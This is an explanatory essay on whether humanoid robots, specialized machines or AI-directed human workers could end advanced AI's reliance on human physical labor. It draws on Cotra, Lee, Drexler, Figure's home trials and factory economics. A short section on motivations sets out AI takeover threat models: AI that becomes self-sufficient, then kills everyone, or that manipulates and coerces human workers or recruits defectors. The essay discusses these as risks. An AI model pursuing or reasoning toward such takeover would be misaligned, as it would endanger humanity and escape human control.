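# Humanoid robots and advanced AI's dependence on human physical labor

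## What the physical-labor bottleneck is and what removing it would mean

Humanoid robots have roughly the shape, reach and hands of a person. People who study advanced AI are interested in them because AI's abilities are uneven. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems now produce original mathematical proofs, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But people still build, supply and repair the physical infrastructure these systems run on.

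The physical-labor bottleneck is the limit that AI's reliance on human labor places on what it can bring about in the physical world. Cheap, capable humanoids might remove it, as might single-task machines or a mix of robots with different bodies. In the meantime, people following an AI system's instructions could ease it considerably.

### One data center, traced back to the mine

One of the places OpenAI runs its models is a campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), a profile based on satellite images, filings and company statements, estimates that the campus has the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. The computers alone draw 824 megawatts, and the site cost about $31 billion.

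When hardware in the halls fails, somebody has to swap it. *The GPU fleet that fixes itself*, by the data center operator Nscale, describes a process in which software finds the fault, an engineer walks into the hall and makes the repair, and software checks the result. Oracle, which owns the Abilene chips, advertised at least 35 technician jobs there and several more for the night shift, and required applicants to live within 50 miles, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle hiring for Abilene, Texas, Stargate data center roles*.

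Estimates of the permanent workforce vary widely. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that the developers guaranteed the city only 57 jobs, though one of them expected more than 100 technicians, turbine operators and maintenance workers. Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700 on-site jobs in a promotional fact sheet, but that total includes a planned expansion nearby. Even the highest estimate is small for a machine of this size, but the machine would still need human workers.

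Construction took far more people. By Oracle's own count, it had taken nearly 20 million worker hours as of June, with up to 9,000 workers on site (Souders, 2026, *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*). At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 10,000 years of full-time work, and half the buildings were not yet running. Data centers need electricians during construction and for as long as they operate, and a local builder told the Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to finish than before the data centers came.

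The campus also needs power, which it draws from the Texas grid and its own gas turbines next door. Epoch AI tracks two substations in satellite images as crews expand one and build the other. The gas wells, pipelines, wind farms and transmission lines that supply the power have their own crews.

Chips have the longest supply chain. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, traces it in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) from the specialized mines that yield very pure quartz, to the silicon wafers made from that quartz, to the lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips. Each step has suppliers, and those suppliers have their own. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a published conversation with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who covers robotics and self-driving cars, observes that if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.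 Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems, but she would like somebody to map the whole chain and count them.

### The machines under comparison

The robots familiar from car factories are industrial arms, and millions of them are in use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, for use in industrial automation. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* (July 2026) that these arms beat the human arm on both precision and force. But they mostly repeat motions that an engineer planned in advance, and fitting an arm into a production line can cost several times as much as the arm itself.

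A specialized machine is one that engineers build or set up for a single task or a narrow family of tasks. Examples include an automatic screwdriving station and, in practice, an industrial arm that makes the same weld all day. Most machinery in a modern factory is specialized, and few people would call it robotic.

A mobile manipulator is one or more robot arms on a moving base. The base can have wheels, tracks or legs, and the hands are often simple two-fingered grippers.

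A general-purpose humanoid has roughly human shape, reach and hands, and can do many different jobs without being rebuilt. The ability to do many jobs matters more than the humanlike body. A draft revision of the vocabulary, ISO (2025), defines a humanoid robot only by its body, head, limbs and humanlike movement, so a machine that can do only one task would qualify. Humanoids in this looser sense are already cheap. Binder puts the price of the child-sized G1, from the Chinese company Unitree, at about $13,500. Many of the joints in such machines pair a motor with a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns the motor's speed into force.

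A body also needs something to control it. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, for instance with a headset and hand controllers. Operators were using teleoperation to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s. It lets a company put a robot to work before its software is ready because, as RethinkX's *The disruption of labor requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) to happen* puts it, the human supplies the missing intelligence. But the robot still needs a human worker, so even a million teleoperated humanoids would leave AI about as dependent on people as before.

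The alternative is a robot foundation model, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to control robots on many tasks. Much of the data comes from teleoperation, in which people repeatedly steer a robot through a task and the model learns to imitate the recordings. Large models tend to run too slowly to correct a slipping grip, so systems such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and the robot maker Figure's Helix combine high-level reasoning with a faster control loop. In a review of where robots work, Epoch AI calls the main bottleneck a lack of transfer, the ability to handle objects, places or tasks that a robot did not train on. It notes that most demonstrations show a robot tuned for one task in one setting.

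### Self-sufficient AI and its weaker versions

Discussions of AI's future usually focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a different milestone, self-sufficient AI. By Cotra's definition, a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, mines, power plants and robots that sustain them, is self-sufficient if, were every human to die tomorrow, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely."

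To avoid powering down, the systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything in the Abilene chain. To grow, they would have to extend the chain, from quartz mine to finished building, and find substitutes whenever a material or energy source ran short. They would also have to survive occasional disasters, such as geomagnetic storms.

AGI on its own would not meet the definition. If human crews still ran the power plants, the power would fail soon after the crews were gone, unless the AI could deploy robots very quickly. Cotra considers it an advantage that her milestone depends on deployment. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as fast as they can once the technology allows it. Anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about what will happen, whereas people arguing about "AGI" may only disagree about what the word means.

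She thinks full self-sufficiency would come late, and she suggests earlier, weaker milestones. These differ in how many people a given population of AIs still needs and how much those people have to know. An AI population that needs 100,000 experienced chip-factory engineers is in a very different position from one that needs 1,000 unskilled people wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces. The second arrangement is an extreme case of AI-directed human labor, in which people do physical work while an AI system instructs them, often in real time.

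Cotra and Lee disagree about how low the number could go before it reaches zero. Lee accepts the earpieces but thinks a thousand wearers far too few, and suggests tens of millions. His reason is geography. Logging, mining, climbing telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect fiber all leave some small part that a machine cannot do, and somebody has to be on the spot for each. Cotra thinks millions of robots with only thousands of people around the edges is plausible. (They are also far apart on dates: she expects full self-sufficiency within ten years, more likely than not, while his median is 50.)

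In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a way to measure any industry by how far output would fall if all the people were removed. In every major sector today, it would fall by 100 percent. This is as true of farming with tractors as it was of farming in the year 1000. An industry reaches what she calls "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100 percent, meaning the machines can keep some production going by themselves, though badly. At "parity", losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

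### Why anyone wants to know

Much of the interest comes from worry about AI takeover. An AI system that wiped out humanity while still relying on human technicians would shut down soon afterward, so Cotra thinks AI would need to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone and survive. The funder Coefficient Giving reasons the same way in its call for research, *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, which describes current AI systems as "bottlenecked by their need for human hands".

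Skeptics of AI extinction risk also accept that AI depends on human support. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, and two colleagues set out expecting to show that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he reports that they found extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that an AI attempting it would need four things, including the ability to keep operating without people to support it.

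AI's dependence on human labor protects people less than it may seem to. Cotra points out that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into building what the systems lacked, or could hold power for a long time while people kept doing the physical work. This is also why she cares exactly how many workers the systems would need. Coercing ten million workers takes something like a state, but if a system needed only a few hundred, willing defectors might be enough.

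Other writers are more concerned with growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses the term "industrial explosion" for a proposed period of very fast physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. A country two years ahead would then produce four times as much as its rival. He also worries about domestic politics, since governments that don't need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers have less reason to listen to them.

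### The growth test and the self-sufficiency test

The worry about takeover and the interest in growth turn on different questions, and "does AI still need people?" blurs them.

The growth test is whether a shortage of human labor still limits how fast physical output can expand. At present it does. Binder observes that building many more factories makes little sense without people to staff them, so the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. If machines could do the work, factories could produce the machines needed to staff new factories, along with other goods.

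The self-sufficiency test is whether AI and its machines could maintain and expand themselves without human labor. They fail if even one essential task still requires a person.

Residual tasks are those that still need a person after everything else has been automated. Suppose a country has a million industrial workers, and robots take over every job in its mines, power plants and factories except reconnecting cables by feel inside cramped cabinets, which used to fill 1 percent of working hours. Ten thousand people now do that job, and the other 990,000 are free to learn it. Output could grow as much as a hundredfold before the country ran out of cable-fitters, so it would pass the growth test for a long time. But if a plague killed everyone, the robots would carry on only until enough connections failed to stop the power stations. The country would fail the self-sufficiency test because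 of a job that barely showed up in its economic statistics.

Conversely, a machine economy could pass Cotra's "adequacy" test but fail the growth test. If it had only just reached adequacy, it might survive the plague but expand very slowly. Before the plague, more human workers would still have sped it up enormously.

### Sufficient, necessary, or first

Claims about humanoids in particular also come in several strengths, and writers slide between them.

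One claim is that sufficiently cheap and capable humanoids would end AI's dependence on human physical labor, because they could take over each human job as it stands. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about whether humanoids will become cheap and capable enough. Binder, who does not expect most robots to look human, says in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* that if humanoids could do installation, maintenance and repair at a reasonable cost, there would not be much left to argue about.

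The claim that humanoids are necessary is much stronger, since it rules out every other route. Lee comes close to making it in his conversation with Cotra. He thinks specialized machines will always need a person nearby to bring parts and fix breakdowns, so replacing that person takes a humanoid. Cotra allows that he might be right about the last stretch of automation, but she also sees a path without humanoids, in which very capable AI designs tiny self-replicating machines.

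The third claim is that humanoids would come first. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid, because most equipment suits human workers, and expects other shapes to overtake them once engineers redesign the equipment. Lee expects nearly the opposite, with specialized machines taking 95 to 99 percent of the work and humanoids mattering for the rest. So a warehouse that fills up with wheeled robots is evidence against humanoids coming first, but Lee would not need to change his view on whether they are necessary.

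The think tank RethinkX argues in *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots* that humanoids will dominate because a general-purpose machine can pick up a new skill instantly and fits into places where people already work. The engineer Eric Drexler argues in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* that AI will transform production mainly by designing specialized machines, with humanoids as a retrofit for the jobs that today's factories still leave to people. Binder thinks an AI able to do all remote work could run whatever bodies suited the job, from excavators to arms on wheels, and that only some would resemble a person.

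## The case that humanoids are what AI needs

RethinkX makes the most confident version of the case in *This time, we are the horses*, by Seba, Dorr and Libby. They start with a deliberately expensive humanoid that costs $200,000 over its life and works for 20,000 hours, which puts its labor at $10 an hour. They expect the labor of real humanoids to start out cheaper than that and to fall below $1 an hour before 2035 and below 10 cents before 2045. By the 2040s, they expect humanoids to do virtually anything a person can do. Humanoids would also work in the factories that build humanoids, at first alongside people and eventually without them, until the supply of labor sustains and expands itself. The paper is about economics rather than AI's survival, but an economy like that would pass the growth test and probably the self-sufficiency test.

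The $10 figure holds only if a robot does as much work in an hour as a person. If a humanoid takes four times as long as a person to do a job, replacing one hour of human labor costs $40. Seba and colleagues account for this and propose measuring robots by tasks per hour per dollar. They expect early humanoids to be slower and less competent than people but to win customers on price, as early digital cameras did.

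The consultancy Bain expects robots to rival human labor on cost across a wide range of physical tasks within five years, but it tells most companies it is too soon to spend much on them. Robot makers tend to describe their goal as a robot that can start work anywhere. Adcock (2026), the chief executive of Figure, asks whether a humanoid can "enter a home it has never seen and immediately get to work".

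Timothy B. Lee thinks only a humanoid could replace the person tending a specialized machine, but he does not think one good enough to do that is anywhere close. For most tasks, he argues, a simpler robot can already do 90 percent of the work, and it costs less than a humanoid, lasts longer and is easier to repair. A sensible factory owner would therefore buy the simpler robot and keep a person to set a box of parts beside it.

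He could be right that humanoids are necessary even if every forecast in the RethinkX essay turns out wrong.

Both views rely on the drop-in argument that a humanoid could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace, because doors, ladders, tools and control panels fit human bodies. Figure applies this argument to homes. Tencent Tech's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports the company's reasoning that a wheeled robot needs enough open floor to drive and turn its base, which a cluttered bedroom may not have.

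In practice, some rebuilding happens anyway. When BMW tried an earlier Figure humanoid at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, it added safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's 5G coverage (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). And on a flat factory floor, wheels would often work as well as legs. The drop-in argument is strongest in the places Lee worries about, such as crawl spaces and telephone poles, which nobody is going to rebuild for robots.

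### One body for many small jobs

A data center technician might swap a failed part in the morning, clear away packaging at noon and look for a leak in the afternoon. Engineers could design a machine for each job, but a machine used for only twenty minutes a day may never do enough work to recover its cost. A humanoid that could do all three jobs would spread its cost over the entire shift.

Seba and colleagues think this flexibility is worth even more in a robot than in a person, because a software update could let the same machine work in a factory one day and a restaurant the next.

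Mass production helps too. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), work through an example. Suppose manufacturers have built 100,000 humanoids so far, and the cost falls by 20 percent each time the cumulative total doubles, as it has for solar panels. Multiplying the total by 100,000 takes about 16.6 doublings:

$$0.8^{16.6} \approx 0.025$$

The cost falls by about 97.5 percent, so a $100,000 robot would cost around $2,500. A specialized machine that a factory orders in a batch of fifty never gets past the first few doublings in production. The 20 percent figure is a guess, and humanoids, unlike solar panels, have knees and fingers that wear out.

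The argument is especially strong for the supply chain behind AI. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that companies have a strong incentive to automate a chip factory, but much less reason to automate each of the thousands of obscure suppliers upstream. Cotra answered that automating those suppliers would probably take "a heavy dose of general-purpose robotics". She expects physical work to be automated in the same way as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with methods that were no use for anything else. Then coding, conversation and essay writing came at about the same time, from models trained on a very broad range of material. If robots develop in the same way, nobody will need to design a machine for the small supplier, because a robot that can already do thousands of other jobs will learn that one too.

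But a general-purpose robot doesn't have to look like a person. Cotra's argument would work just as well for arms on a wheeled base, provided they could reach what they needed. Seba and colleagues concede that a crab-like or wheeled body might work better, but they still expect the human form to win for at least the next decade, partly because people would find a giant crab frightening to work beside. That reason is reasonable for restaurants but hardly applies to a factory with nobody in it, which is the case that matters for self-sufficiency. Their better reason is that people can show a humanoid what to do.

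### Learning from recordings of people

Language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet. No comparable store of robot movements exists, and collecting one by teleoperation takes a robot and an operator for every hour of data. But people already spend their days folding, lifting, plugging in and tightening things. Recordings of this activity might directly teach a robot whose arms and hands are in roughly the same places as a person's.

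Figure has committed heavily to the idea. Its dataset of human behavior, Index, grows by about 35 minutes of recorded experience every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a first result, a humanoid that learned to navigate from human video alone.

In September 2026, Figure published a much harder test. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new model, Helix 2.5, to tidy the living room, fold towels and make the bed. The robots had not seen the homes before. They had learned the chores from data collected elsewhere, and Figure checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in that data.

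*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean account of the test, says the robot got no partial credit. Depending on the chore, it had to put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or pull two pillows and both corners of the blanket to the head of the bed and flatten the blanket. It had a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. Each chore had its own version of the model, which Figure used unchanged in every home.

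Figure then ran the same trials with a second model. It had the same design and learned the chores from the same data, but it started from random settings, with no training on Index.

| Chore | Trials per model | Completed without Index | Completed with Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 140 | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 140 | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 140 | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
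| All three | 420 | 35 (8%) | 237 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall comparison as 56 percent against 9 percent, but the counts work out to 8.3 percent for the weaker model.

This is a large effect, and the design is careful for a company demonstration. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar sites as Helix 02 had at a single familiar one, with half as much data on the chores, according to ifanr's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). None of the three chores made up more than 1.9 percent of Index, so Figure had not simply filled the dataset with examples of them.

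Still, Figure ran this test itself, and it compared Index with a weak alternative, a model that started from random settings and had no prior exposure to homes. Figure could have started that model from one already trained on images and text, as it did with Helix 02. The result shows that Index is far better than no prior training, but not how much of the gain comes from learning how people move and how much from exposure to many rooms and objects.

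Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of human data and the robot's performance. It trained models on one, two, four and eight portions of Index. GeekPark's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell each time, and that the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. But this error doesn't directly measure whether the robot can finish chores. For finished chores, Figure's headline comparison has only two points, no Index and the full pretraining, which are too few to show how performance would change with more data.

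Tony Zhao, who runs the competing home-robot company Sunday Robotics, replied that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization, and Figure's robots had failed 183 times. Sunday's own system had recently folded 778 garments in 785 attempts. GeekPark rightly warns against comparing the two numbers, since Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted sets of four towels. If every towel had the same independent chance of success, a 62 percent success rate for sets of four would mean about 89 percent for each towel. The same rough calculation gives about 94 percent for each toy.

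That makes the robots look more capable, but it also shows how far they have to go. Most maintenance jobs are chains of steps like these, and a robot that succeeds at each step 94 percent of the time will complete fewer than half of its fourteen-step repairs. It would need a person nearby for the rest, which is Lee's complaint about specialized machines. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing a humanoid of his own, went further than Zhao and called the results evidence that robots trained by imitation cannot generalize. That seems too harsh, because by his definition a system generalizes only if it works every time in a new place. A sixfold improvement in unfamiliar houses is at least a good start. Salvador notes that Figure itself cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

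### Does the data need a human-shaped robot?

The Helix 2.5 test has a bigger gap as evidence for humanoids. Both models controlled the same kind of robot, so the experiment compares training data and doesn't test whether a pair of arms on wheels would have gained just as much from Index.

There are good reasons to think that robots with other bodies can also benefit from human video. One is the navigation result in Figure's earlier project, in which the humanoid learned from such video to produce simple commands for how fast to move across the floor and how fast to turn. A wheeled base can follow these commands as easily as legs can.

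Handling objects is more difficult, because a two-fingered gripper can't copy what a hand does. *PhysBrain* (2025) acknowledges that this mismatch rules out using first-person human video directly, so its software converts the videos into structured lessons about what is happening and what should come next. A model trained on these lessons before it learns to control a robot needs less robot data and succeeds more often. The lessons helped most with planning, and a plan for clearing a table is much the same whatever kind of body carries it out.

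Other researchers have had to do less to adapt human data for robots. In a 2025 paper cited in *EgoLAP* (2026), Simar Kareer and colleagues found that robot models begin to learn from recordings of people once the models have trained on a wide enough variety of scenes, tasks and robot bodies. Several of the researchers work at Physical Intelligence, whose robots mostly use simple grippers. If the finding holds up, human data can be made useful either by giving a robot a humanlike body or by training its model broadly on many other bodies.

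Skills can also pass from one robot to another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) tested this with a two-armed research robot called ALOHA, a pair of Franka arms and a humanoid called Apollo. It scored the Franka arms on movements, such as opening a drawer, that appeared in ALOHA's training data but not in the Franka data. It also tested transfer from Apollo to the Franka arms. To the extent that this works, skills that humanoids learn from people could be transferred to robots with very different bodies.

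The human shape probably still has some advantage. Translating human movements to a different body loses detail, which matters most in tasks that depend on the position of each finger, such as threading a cable or feeling for a latch. A direct test would train a humanoid and a wheeled pair of arms on the same human recordings, then compare how well they do the same chores. Without such a test, the data argument gives developers a good reason to start with humanoids but is rather weak support for the claim that AI could never manage without them.

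### An early stage, or the sign to watch

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect humanoids to have an early advantage and then lose it as engineers redesign the equipment around them. In their research note for Forethought, they expect robots to begin replacing human workers on a large scale only after AI has made those workers much more productive by directing them. A network of factories would copy the robots, with machines of many shapes making parts for other machines, rather than each humanoid building a copy of itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts a shift from humanoids to special-purpose robots.

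An industrial explosion would reduce humanoids' advantage of fitting into workplaces built for people, possibly quickly, because most equipment would be new. After three doublings of the world's stock of factories and machinery, at most an eighth of it could date from before the boom, and the designers of the rest would not have needed to leave room for human workers.

This plan does worse on the self-sufficiency test. If people disappeared early on, the machines would be left with power stations, mines and chip factories full of ladders, hatches and hand-turned valves, and little time to replace them. Humanoids would be most valuable then, even if they were a poor choice for a factory designed from scratch.

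Lee treats the number of humanoids as the main thing to watch, calling them "a canary in the coal mine". If robotics advances rapidly but companies build very few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role that AI would struggle to fill. If humanoids replace a growing share of the workforce, he can imagine that share reaching 100 percent after a decade or so.

Lee thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Having to modify the machines would mean giving up part of the drop-in argument. He would be less impressed by large numbers of fragile humanoids. One that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor creates nearly as much work as it saves. Cotra points out that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year and that they aren't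 very useful yet, so production figures need to include what the robots cost, how long they last and what work they do.

Cotra would also watch whether the AI supply chain needs fewer people over time, whatever kind of machine replaces them. Suppose that over the next few years mines and chip factories shed most of their workers while humanoid production stays flat. Lee would say that specialized machines had taken over the easy 95 percent of the work, as he expected, and that the remaining people would be very hard to replace. Cotra would still count the smaller workforce as real progress toward self-sufficiency.

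## The case that specialized machines would do the work

Eric Drexler focuses more on the work specialized machines can take over than on the jobs that would remain. In an essay for AI Prospects, he argues that factories full of humanoids building humanoids are easy to imagine but a poor guide to how AI will change production. Specialized machines aren't more common partly because each new one needs its own design and unusual parts, which are expensive. Drexler expects AI to lower that cost.

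In his picture, a generative model designs a production machine, using only parts that existing tools can make. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers then produce the parts with very little labor, because software can usually program the tools once the design exists. The machines make products, or parts for more machines. Most of the intelligence goes into the design, and the machines may need hardly any.

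### A thousand simple devices

Drexler's main example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. One factory buys 1,000 general-purpose robots, which do the work in parallel. Another sends the product down a chain of 1,000 devices that each make one motion. Drexler supposes that a device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast.

Let a robot cost P and take time t for each motion. A robot that makes the whole product by itself finishes one every 1,000t, so all 1,000 robots together finish one every t, and they cost 1,000P. Once the chain is full, a product comes off the end every t/10, and the chain costs only 10P. The chain's advantage in output per unit of cost is therefore:

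$$\frac{(10/t)\,/\,10P}{(1/t)\,/\,1{,}000P} = 1{,}000$$

The 1,000 depends only on two guesses multiplied together, the price ratio of 100 and the speed ratio of 10. A product with only 50 motions would give the same answer.

Trade figures are less favorable on price. Sprovieri (2013), in *Motion Control*, quotes an estimate of about $5,000 for a single motor-driven axis with its mechanics and controls, and $20,000 to $25,000 for a small factory robot, or four to five times as much. The prices are old, and a programmable axis is more complex than the simple devices Drexler has in mind. But some robots are now very cheap too, such as Unitree's small G1 humanoid, which costs less than three of those axes.

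How much faster specialized machines are than humanoids varies widely with the task. The best humanoid demonstrations in parcel sorting reach about 1,000 picks an hour, while specialized robots manage between 1,300 and nearly 3,000, according to *Humanoids won’t scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026). Edwards's company, Plus One Robotics, sells parcel-handling systems. Parcels come in all shapes, which makes them a hard case for Drexler's argument. At the other extreme, Drexler mentions in *The Platform* a machine that can make only one product but can assemble more than 300 million units of it a year, or nearly ten a second.

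If the devices cost a fifth as much as robots and worked three times as fast, their advantage would be 15-fold rather than 1,000-fold, which would still be enough to decide most purchases.

But the calculation also assumes steady volume, a fixed design and full use. If orders fall by 90 percent, the owner of the robots can use most of them for something else, while the owner of the chain has an expensive machine that sits idle 90 percent of the time. If a designer moves one screw, the robots need new instructions, but the chain may need a new device. The price of the devices also does not include the engineering needed to make 1,000 of them work together.

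Long chains are also fragile. Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, give the chance that a production line gets through a cycle without a fault as

$$Y = \rho^n$$

where n is the number of stations and ρ is the reliability of each. With 50 stations that each work 99.9 percent of the time, the line completes about 95 percent of its cycles. With Drexler's 1,000 devices, it would complete only 37 percent. Each device would have to fail just once in 100,000 cycles for the chain to make about 100 products between faults. A robot making all 1,000 motions would need the same reliability per motion, but when one robot jams, the other 999 carry on. Engineers can soften the problem by storing some half-finished products between stations, so that one stoppage doesn't halt the whole line.

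### New motors in an old factory

*The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*, published in July 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing humanoids to the first electric motors in factories. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they kept their old layout, with several floors arranged around a central engine, and productivity improved only a little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the floor around the flow of production. The think tank expects humanoids to be useful as "transition labor" in existing factories, but it expects larger gains from redesigning the factory.

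The analogy supports redesigning factories more than it supports any particular machine. The motors that disappointed people in the old buildings also made the new layout possible, so humanoids could conceivably remain useful after a redesign too.

A more direct argument is that a humanoid is basically a pair of industrial arms on a moving base. The arms contain the same kinds of joints and reducers as a factory robot, and the legs and torso mostly carry them to the workstation. If a conveyor brings the work to the arms, the legs add cost but do little useful work. For some jobs the human form won't work at all, such as lifting 2,000 kilograms, working in extreme heat, or moving semiconductor wafers without contaminating them. Every AI chip depends on this kind of wafer handling.

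The Foundation and Drexler disagree, though, about what should replace the human shape. Drexler wants to redesign the work to remove variation, so that simple machines can do it. The Foundation favors industrial arms that can cope with variation. At present, an arm usually needs every part to arrive in the same place and at the same angle, which is why arms cost so much to install. With better vision and control of force, arms could take on work that is still largely manual because no two pieces are alike, such as sewing limp fabric, fitting the wiring in a car or grinding rough metal castings. An arm that could do all this would have much of a humanoid's flexibility, even if it were bolted to the floor.

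### When a special machine pays for itself

The choice between special and general machines depends on how often a factory needs to repeat an operation. Let F be the cost of designing, building and installing the special machine, and let c_s be the cost of each operation it performs. Let c_g be the cost of the same operation when a general robot does it. After n operations, the special machine has cost F + c_s n in total and the robot has cost c_g n. The special machine is cheaper when

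$$F + c_s n < c_g n \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{F}{c_g - c_s}$$

This works only if c_g is larger than c_s. If the robot is just as cheap per operation, the special machine never recovers its set-up cost. (Robots need some setting up too, so F is really the difference between the two set-up costs.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a special machine costs $500,000 to set up and 1 cent per operation, while a general robot costs 5 cents per operation. The special machine saves 4 cents per operation, so it breaks even after 12.5 million operations. A factory that needs 50 million operations a year would recover the setup cost in three months. One that needs a million a year would need twelve and a half years, and by then the product would probably have changed.

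Better AI could lower F by making design cheaper, but it could also lower c_g by making general robots faster and more reliable. The table continues the invented example, with the special machine's cost held at 1 cent per operation.

| Situation | Set-up cost F | Robot's cost per operation | Break-even number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $500,000 | 5 cents | 12.5 million |
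| Only design improves | $100,000 | 5 cents | 2.5 million |
| Only robots improve | $500,000 | 2 cents | 50 million |
| Both improve | $100,000 | 2 cents | 10 million |
| Both improve, robots by more | $100,000 | 1.5 cents | 20 million |

The break-even point falls only if AI cuts the set-up cost by a larger proportion than it cuts the gap between the two operating costs. In the fourth row, AI cuts the set-up cost by 80 percent and the gap by 75 percent, so the break-even point changes very little. If the robot's operating cost fell by another half-cent, special machines would be worthwhile in fewer cases than before, even though they would be much cheaper to design.

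Drexler's own example of progress is good evidence that AI can make engineering cheaper, but it could count on either side because the engineering was for a robot arm. He quotes a BBC report about a Chinese company whose chess-playing machine needed a robotic arm that would have pushed the price to around $40,000. The company said that using AI for some of the engineering had brought the cost down to $1,000.

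AI can already help with parts of machine design. *INGRID* (Jia, Zhang and Chirikjian, 2025) describes a system built on language models that designs parallel mechanisms, in which several linkages move a single platform together. The system works out which movements the mechanism must allow, chooses the joints, connects them into chains and assembles the chains into a complete design. It is meant to let researchers with no special training in robotics create such mechanisms. A production line, however, needs many mechanisms, along with sensors, software, a supply of parts and a way to clear jams.

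Engineers have found it harder to get AI to handle all of this together. In a May 2026 chapter of the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, Faez Ahmed, Wei Chen and Mark Fuge ask why machines can't yet design other machines. They distinguish depth, which is skill at specialized tasks such as modeling shapes or optimizing a part, from breadth, which is the ability to combine knowledge across fields and across a product's whole life. They find both lacking and call AI "more promise than practice" in real engineering design, though that judgment could go out of date quickly. Drexler's proposal needs a lot of breadth, because he wants AI to design the product, the machine that makes it and the machine's surroundings together.

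Even free designs would not bring F to zero, because someone still has to build the machine and get it working. AI may help with that work too, but it may help general robots more. In October 2026, FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, announced an AI vision system for machining with the slogan "Zero Setup. Zero Programming." If the system works as advertised, an ordinary robot arm could switch between parts at almost no cost. Fang and colleagues, all affiliated with a robotics company, expect falling changeover costs to make small factories near their customers viable.

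A special machine is worth building in every row of the table for a product that sells in the hundreds of millions, and in no row for a one-off repair. An industrial explosion would increase the volume of many products, which supports Drexler's argument. But if AI also redesigned those products every few months, each machine would have less time to pay for itself.

### How far nearly unstaffed factories go

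Some factories already run for long periods with nobody on the floor, an arrangement known as lights-out manufacturing. By 2003, the most famous example, FANUC's plant near Mount Fuji, could run unsupervised for up to a month, with robots building about 50 other robots a day, according to a CNN Money report cited in VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*. People still repeat that figure, but FANUC's current *Introduction of Factories* makes the more modest claim that its machining shops can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. Elsewhere in the company, people work alongside robots to assemble heavy parts and machine-tool spindles.

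The machining factory at Tsukuba, which opened in 2018, makes parts for FANUC's robots. Robots there pick raw pieces out of jumbled bins, load them into machine tools and remove the rough edges, while driverless vehicles connect the stages. If a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again, because small stoppages are a serious problem when nobody is around to clear them. But FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* lists visual inspection and screw inspection among jobs that are still difficult to automate. Industrial Automation India notes that people also program and supervise the robots and carry out preventive maintenance.

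Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing does a harder job, since phones are fiddly to assemble and the models change often. Schmidt's *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, based on a tour at the company's invitation, reports that the line is 81 percent automated. A conventional line needed about 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour. Xiaomi's makes 600 an hour, about four times as many per employee, but it still needs 220 employees.

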